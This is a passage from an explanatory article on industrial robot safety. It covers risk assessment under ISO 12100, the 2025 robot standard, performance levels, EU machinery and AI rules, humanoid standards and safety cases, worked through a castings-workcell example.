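2. Identify the hazards in every task, including set-up, cleaning and repair.
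3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.

The worker who leans across the bench should come up in the second step, but only if the integrator watches people work there or asks them about it. A published checklist would probably not help. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) says in its introduction that a complete list of hazards is impossible because their sources are often unique to one application.

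ISO 12100 also sets an order for reducing risks. The integrator first tries to design the hazard out, for instance by moving the bench beyond the arm's reach. If that isn't practical, the integrator adds a safeguard, such as a second scanner that covers the far side. Warnings and training come last, because a sign that forbids leaning works only if people obey it. The integrator then repeats the assessment, since a new measure can bring a new hazard. For example, a panel behind the bench would keep people out but might give the arm something to trap a hand against.

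### What the arm's maker certifies

The first part of the robot standard covers the arm as the maker supplies it. ISO (2025) treats the arm as partly completed machinery because it doesn't yet have a tool or a task. Under European law, the maker signs a declaration of incorporation and supplies instructions for building the arm into a complete machine. The declaration covers only the design of the arm, not the finished workcell.

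The maker can establish much about a robot's safety in a test hall. The 2025 edition contains a mandatory method for measuring the arm's stopping time and stopping distance, which an integrator needs for speed and separation monitoring. It also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment. Their control systems have to meet lower requirements, and the maker has to measure their maximum force. Most industrial robots will be in Class II.

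ISO notes that welding, laser cutting and machining can create further hazards, and leaves these to whoever designs the application. For example, the maker of a robot arm that handles castings can't assess the sharp edge of a casting it has never seen.

### What the integrator must validate on site

In 2025, ISO moved most of ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 document on shared workspaces, into the second part of the robot standard. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application".

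Certifying a robot arm can't establish that contact with it will be harmless, because the risk of harm also depends on the tool and the surroundings, which the integrator chooses.

The second part has a chapter on verification and validation, with separate headings for guards and protective devices, the settings of safety functions, and the limits on contact with the body. In the castings cell, a thorough integrator would do at least the following:

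- Time the arm's stops with the heaviest casting, at full speed and at full stretch.
- Approach the cell from every side, including from behind the bench, to see whether the arm stops.
- Compare the detection zones stored in the scanner with those in the safety calculation.
- Measure the force and pressure of any contact that the design permits, with a casting in the gripper.

The first, third and fourth are mostly verification, because each compares a measurement or setting with a written figure. The second can become validation if the integrator asks the people who work there to show how they use the bench. A test in which someone only walks towards the scanner at a steady pace will repeat the original mistake.

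The standard's separation-distance formula is mandatory, but its annexes on contact limits and on validating power and force limiting are informative, meaning they only give guidance. An integrator is therefore normally free to justify another method, which could be an advantage given the problems with the contact formula, but a careless integrator also has more room to choose a convenient test.

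### The user's duties and later changes

The integrator hands the workcell over with an instruction handbook. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* advises users to read the standard's section on information for use, which describes everything they should receive, including an explanation of the whole cell, its intended use and its limits. Without this information, an employer can't tell when a change goes beyond what the integrator validated.

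After the handover, the employer trains workers, maintains the safeguards and checks that people use the cell as intended. These duties come mainly from workplace safety law. ISO notes that a user may also be the integrator. A factory that buys an arm and installs it with its own staff must also do the integrator's assessment and validation.

| Party | What it can establish | What it usually can't know |
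|---|---|---|
| Maker | Stopping times, force limits and reliability of the arm | The tool, the layout and the people |
| Integrator | Whether the installed cell protects people in the tasks it was designed for | How work will change after handover |
| User | How people actually work there, and whether safeguards still function | The internal design of the arm and its software |

Later changes, such as the software edit on the tile vehicle, are the weak point in this arrangement. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, a person who makes a substantial modification, physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the part it affects. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs new protection. The rule should discourage casual edits, but it only helps if the person making the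 edit realises that changing a map can count as modifying the machine.

### Performance levels

A safety function, such as the scanner's protective stop, can itself break down. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that they would not work when someone needed them. The grades run from *a* to *e*:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the highest rate allowed |
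|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times assume continuous operation. Level d is the one that Thumm, Frei and colleagues were aiming for with their camera system.

To choose the level, a designer imagines the cell without the safety function and asks whether an injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long periods, and whether they could realistically get out of the way. In the castings cell, the answer to all three might be yes, which leads to level d. If people could not get out of the way, the level would be e.

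The designer then adds up the failure rates of the parts the function needs. Suppose the scanner has a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the arm's stopping circuit 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. A cheaper scanner with a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ would also qualify for level d by itself, but it would raise the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and reduce the whole function to level c. An integrator therefore can't assume that a function built from level d parts is itself level d.

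Developers derive these rates from component data and circuit design, because measuring them directly would take millions of operating hours. Duplicate channels and automatic fault detection can lower the rates. The standard also sets rules for avoiding design errors and for preventing a single cause, such as overheating, from disabling both channels at once.

Earlier editions of the robot standard required level d, with a design that tolerates any single fault, for safety functions in general. The 2025 edition assigns a default level to each function. IBF Solutions lists level d for the protective stop and for monitoring reduced speed, and level c for the emergency stop. The lower level for the emergency stop seems reasonable, because it is a backup that depends on somebody noticing the danger and pressing a button. Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive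 risk assessment. (The article calls the annex with these levels informative, but the standard's own table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative.)

### A reliable function with the wrong specification

A performance level does not account for harm from a safety function that works as specified but was specified wrongly. Suppose the original scanner's stop function had a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the cell ran for 4,000 hours a year, the chance of a dangerous failure in a year would be about 0.2%. If workers leaned across the bench twice every working day, they would be within the arm's reach, undetected, about 500 times a year. The function would still be rated level d, because none of those events involves a fault.

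The reduced-speed function has a similar weakness. A level d monitor very reliably keeps the arm at or below 250 millimetres per second, but a heavy arm can exceed the force limit for a clamped chest even at that speed.

ISO 13849 requires "validation", and its second part is devoted to it. There the word mostly means confirming that the safety functions meet their specification and reach the required performance level. An engineer checks the circuit diagrams and calculations, then tests the functions and deliberately introduces faults. For example, the engineer might disconnect one of the scanner's two signal wires and check that the arm stops and can't restart. In the rest of the castings example, most of this is called verification.

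The standard asks engineers to check beforehand that the specification is complete and consistent for the intended use. That check could reveal the missing protection behind the bench. But engineers usually do it on paper, and one who knows only the drawings may find nothing missing. A document titled "validation report" can therefore be accurate and thorough even if no one has watched a person use the workcell.

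### Hazards without a fault

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, an automatic braking system might fail to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle because its designers never considered that shape. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much.

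ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. They search for unknown hazards with analysis, varied simulations and driving on real roads, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 12100 gives robot engineers guidance on all hazards, including foreseeable misuse and hazards that do not involve a fault. It gives less guidance on finding situations that nobody has thought of. To find them, an integrator could adapt the approach in ISO 21448 by varying people's posture, clothing and route around the cell, and recording which combinations the sensors miss.

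The approach would be harder to apply fully to robots, because a carmaker can spread the cost of a long search over a million identical vehicles, whereas an integrator may build a workcell only once. Searching cannot establish how many unknown hazards remain in a car or a factory, but a few hours of searching behind the bench would have cost little.

### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

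The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both 2025 parts of the robot standard under the old Directive on 7 September 2026, and it repeals that list on 20 January 2027. The presumption of conformity therefore lasts only about 19 weeks unless the Commission lists the standard again under the Regulation. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the British edition, includes a table that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements of the Directive, not the Regulation. In January 2025, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to revise their machinery standards for the Regulation.

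The formulas and tests in an unlisted standard do not change on 20 January, and a manufacturer can still use the results as evidence. Without the presumption of conformity, however, the manufacturer itself has to show how those results meet each legal requirement.

The Regulation also covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, such as a person-detecting camera that goes on learning after installation. To assess such a component, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that the maker trains once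 and then freezes. The answer matters a great deal for systems that rely on a trained model, such as Thumm, Frei and colleagues' camera system.

The AI Act was due to apply to many of the same machines, but the European Union amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. AI in machinery no longer has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an account by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety standards, the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

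The new requirements have to reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reports could fill some of the gaps in accident records, at least for robots with high-risk AI. Until the new requirements apply, a learned safety component has to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) stresses that the later dates for AI do not postpone the Regulation itself.

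The amended Act also clarifies that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the castings cell, a camera that detects people would be a safety component, while software that rejects cracked castings normally would not. A learned controller that moves the arm is harder to classify. Its failure could injure someone if nothing else limits the arm, but perhaps not if a separate program, such as SARA shield, checks every motion.

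### Robots in homes and robots that balance

The robot standard applies only to workplaces, where the people nearby are working adults. It excludes consumer products, healthcare, places open to the public, and the mobility hazards of robot arms mounted on moving platforms. The humanoid that kicked a child at a show was therefore outside its scope.

Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, published in 2014. Its revision was in the final stage of approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise when a person and a robot respond to each other. Lee also argues that older people, often the main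 intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

The complaint about enforcement is the weakest part of this criticism, because ISO cannot enforce its standards and governments decide whether to give them legal force. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two makers could assess the same risk, reach different conclusions and both claim to comply. However, common limits would be hard to set and might give false confidence without injury data on children and frail people. ISO has a separate working group on biomechanical data and validation methods, which could eventually supply some of the missing data and test methods.

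Lee's point about representation would be easier to act on. If the people who write a standard have to decide whose walking and reactions count as normal, they can at least include people who walk or react slowly.

Cutting the power to a robot that has to balance, such as a humanoid, can make it fall. According to the 2025 proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, existing standards are not enough for these robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

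The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the work. Publication before mid-2028 therefore seems unlikely.

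This first part covers only the robot. ISO plans to develop a second part, on integration, separately. A factory that installs a humanoid in 2027 will therefore have no dedicated standard for validating the application, the part of the work that depends most on the site. It can still assess risk under ISO 12100, and it could begin by measuring the robot's worst stopping time and restricting its route, as researchers have done with their own humanoid.

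China is planning standards on a larger scale. A draft guideline from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, on subjects that include testing, safety governance and ethics, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft was open for comment until 23 September. It would also give robots unique identifiers, which could help investigators link accidents involving the same machine. The ministry counts more than 400 humanoid models developed in China, so common tests would be valuable. How well the standards protect people will depend less on their number than on whether any of them set pass-or-fail limits.

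### Safety cases

Where no standard fits, a developer can bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, and the American standard UL 4600 requires them for driverless vehicles.

A small part of a safety case for the original castings cell might begin with the claim that the moving arm never strikes anyone. The argument is that the arm always stops before a person can reach it. This depends on four smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumption:

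| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects everyone who comes within reach | Tests in which people walked towards the arm | Everyone within reach has their legs in the beam |
| The arm stops within half a second of the signal | Proof of the controller and 50 timed stops | The brakes and the load stay as they were in the tests |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | A week of camera recordings | That week was typical |
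| The stop function rarely fails | Calculation for performance level d | The component data suit a dusty workshop |

Each kind of evidence supports a different row, so a strong result in one can't make up for a weak result in another. The proof strengthens the second row but not the first. Even in the second row, 50 stops without a slow one would still be consistent with up to about 6% of stops being slow, at 95% confidence.

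The assumptions column is the most useful for a reviewer. A reviewer who reads that everyone within reach has their legs in the beam can look behind the bench in the workshop and see that this is false. The top claim then fails, however good the other three rows are. The integrator has to move the bench or add a sensor, then replace the first row's evidence with new tests.

The main objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, whereas hazard analysis should look for ways it is not. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had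 assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long.

Defenders reply that the bias comes from people's incentives and would affect any other method too. An integrator facing a deadline can work through the clauses of a standard just as uncritically, and a completed checklist gives a reviewer fewer assumptions to challenge. The defenders recommend writing possible objections into the case, such as "a person could be within reach without being in the beam", and keeping each one open until someone has evidence against it. An independent reviewer can then try to disprove the top claim, much as Schwammberger and colleagues proposed testing the assumptions behind a proof.

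The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the reviewer having enough time, access to the site and the authority to delay the installation. Few studies have measured whether writing safety cases in this way uncovers more hazards than other methods. An integrator could start by giving the table above to the people who use the bench and asking them which row is wrong.
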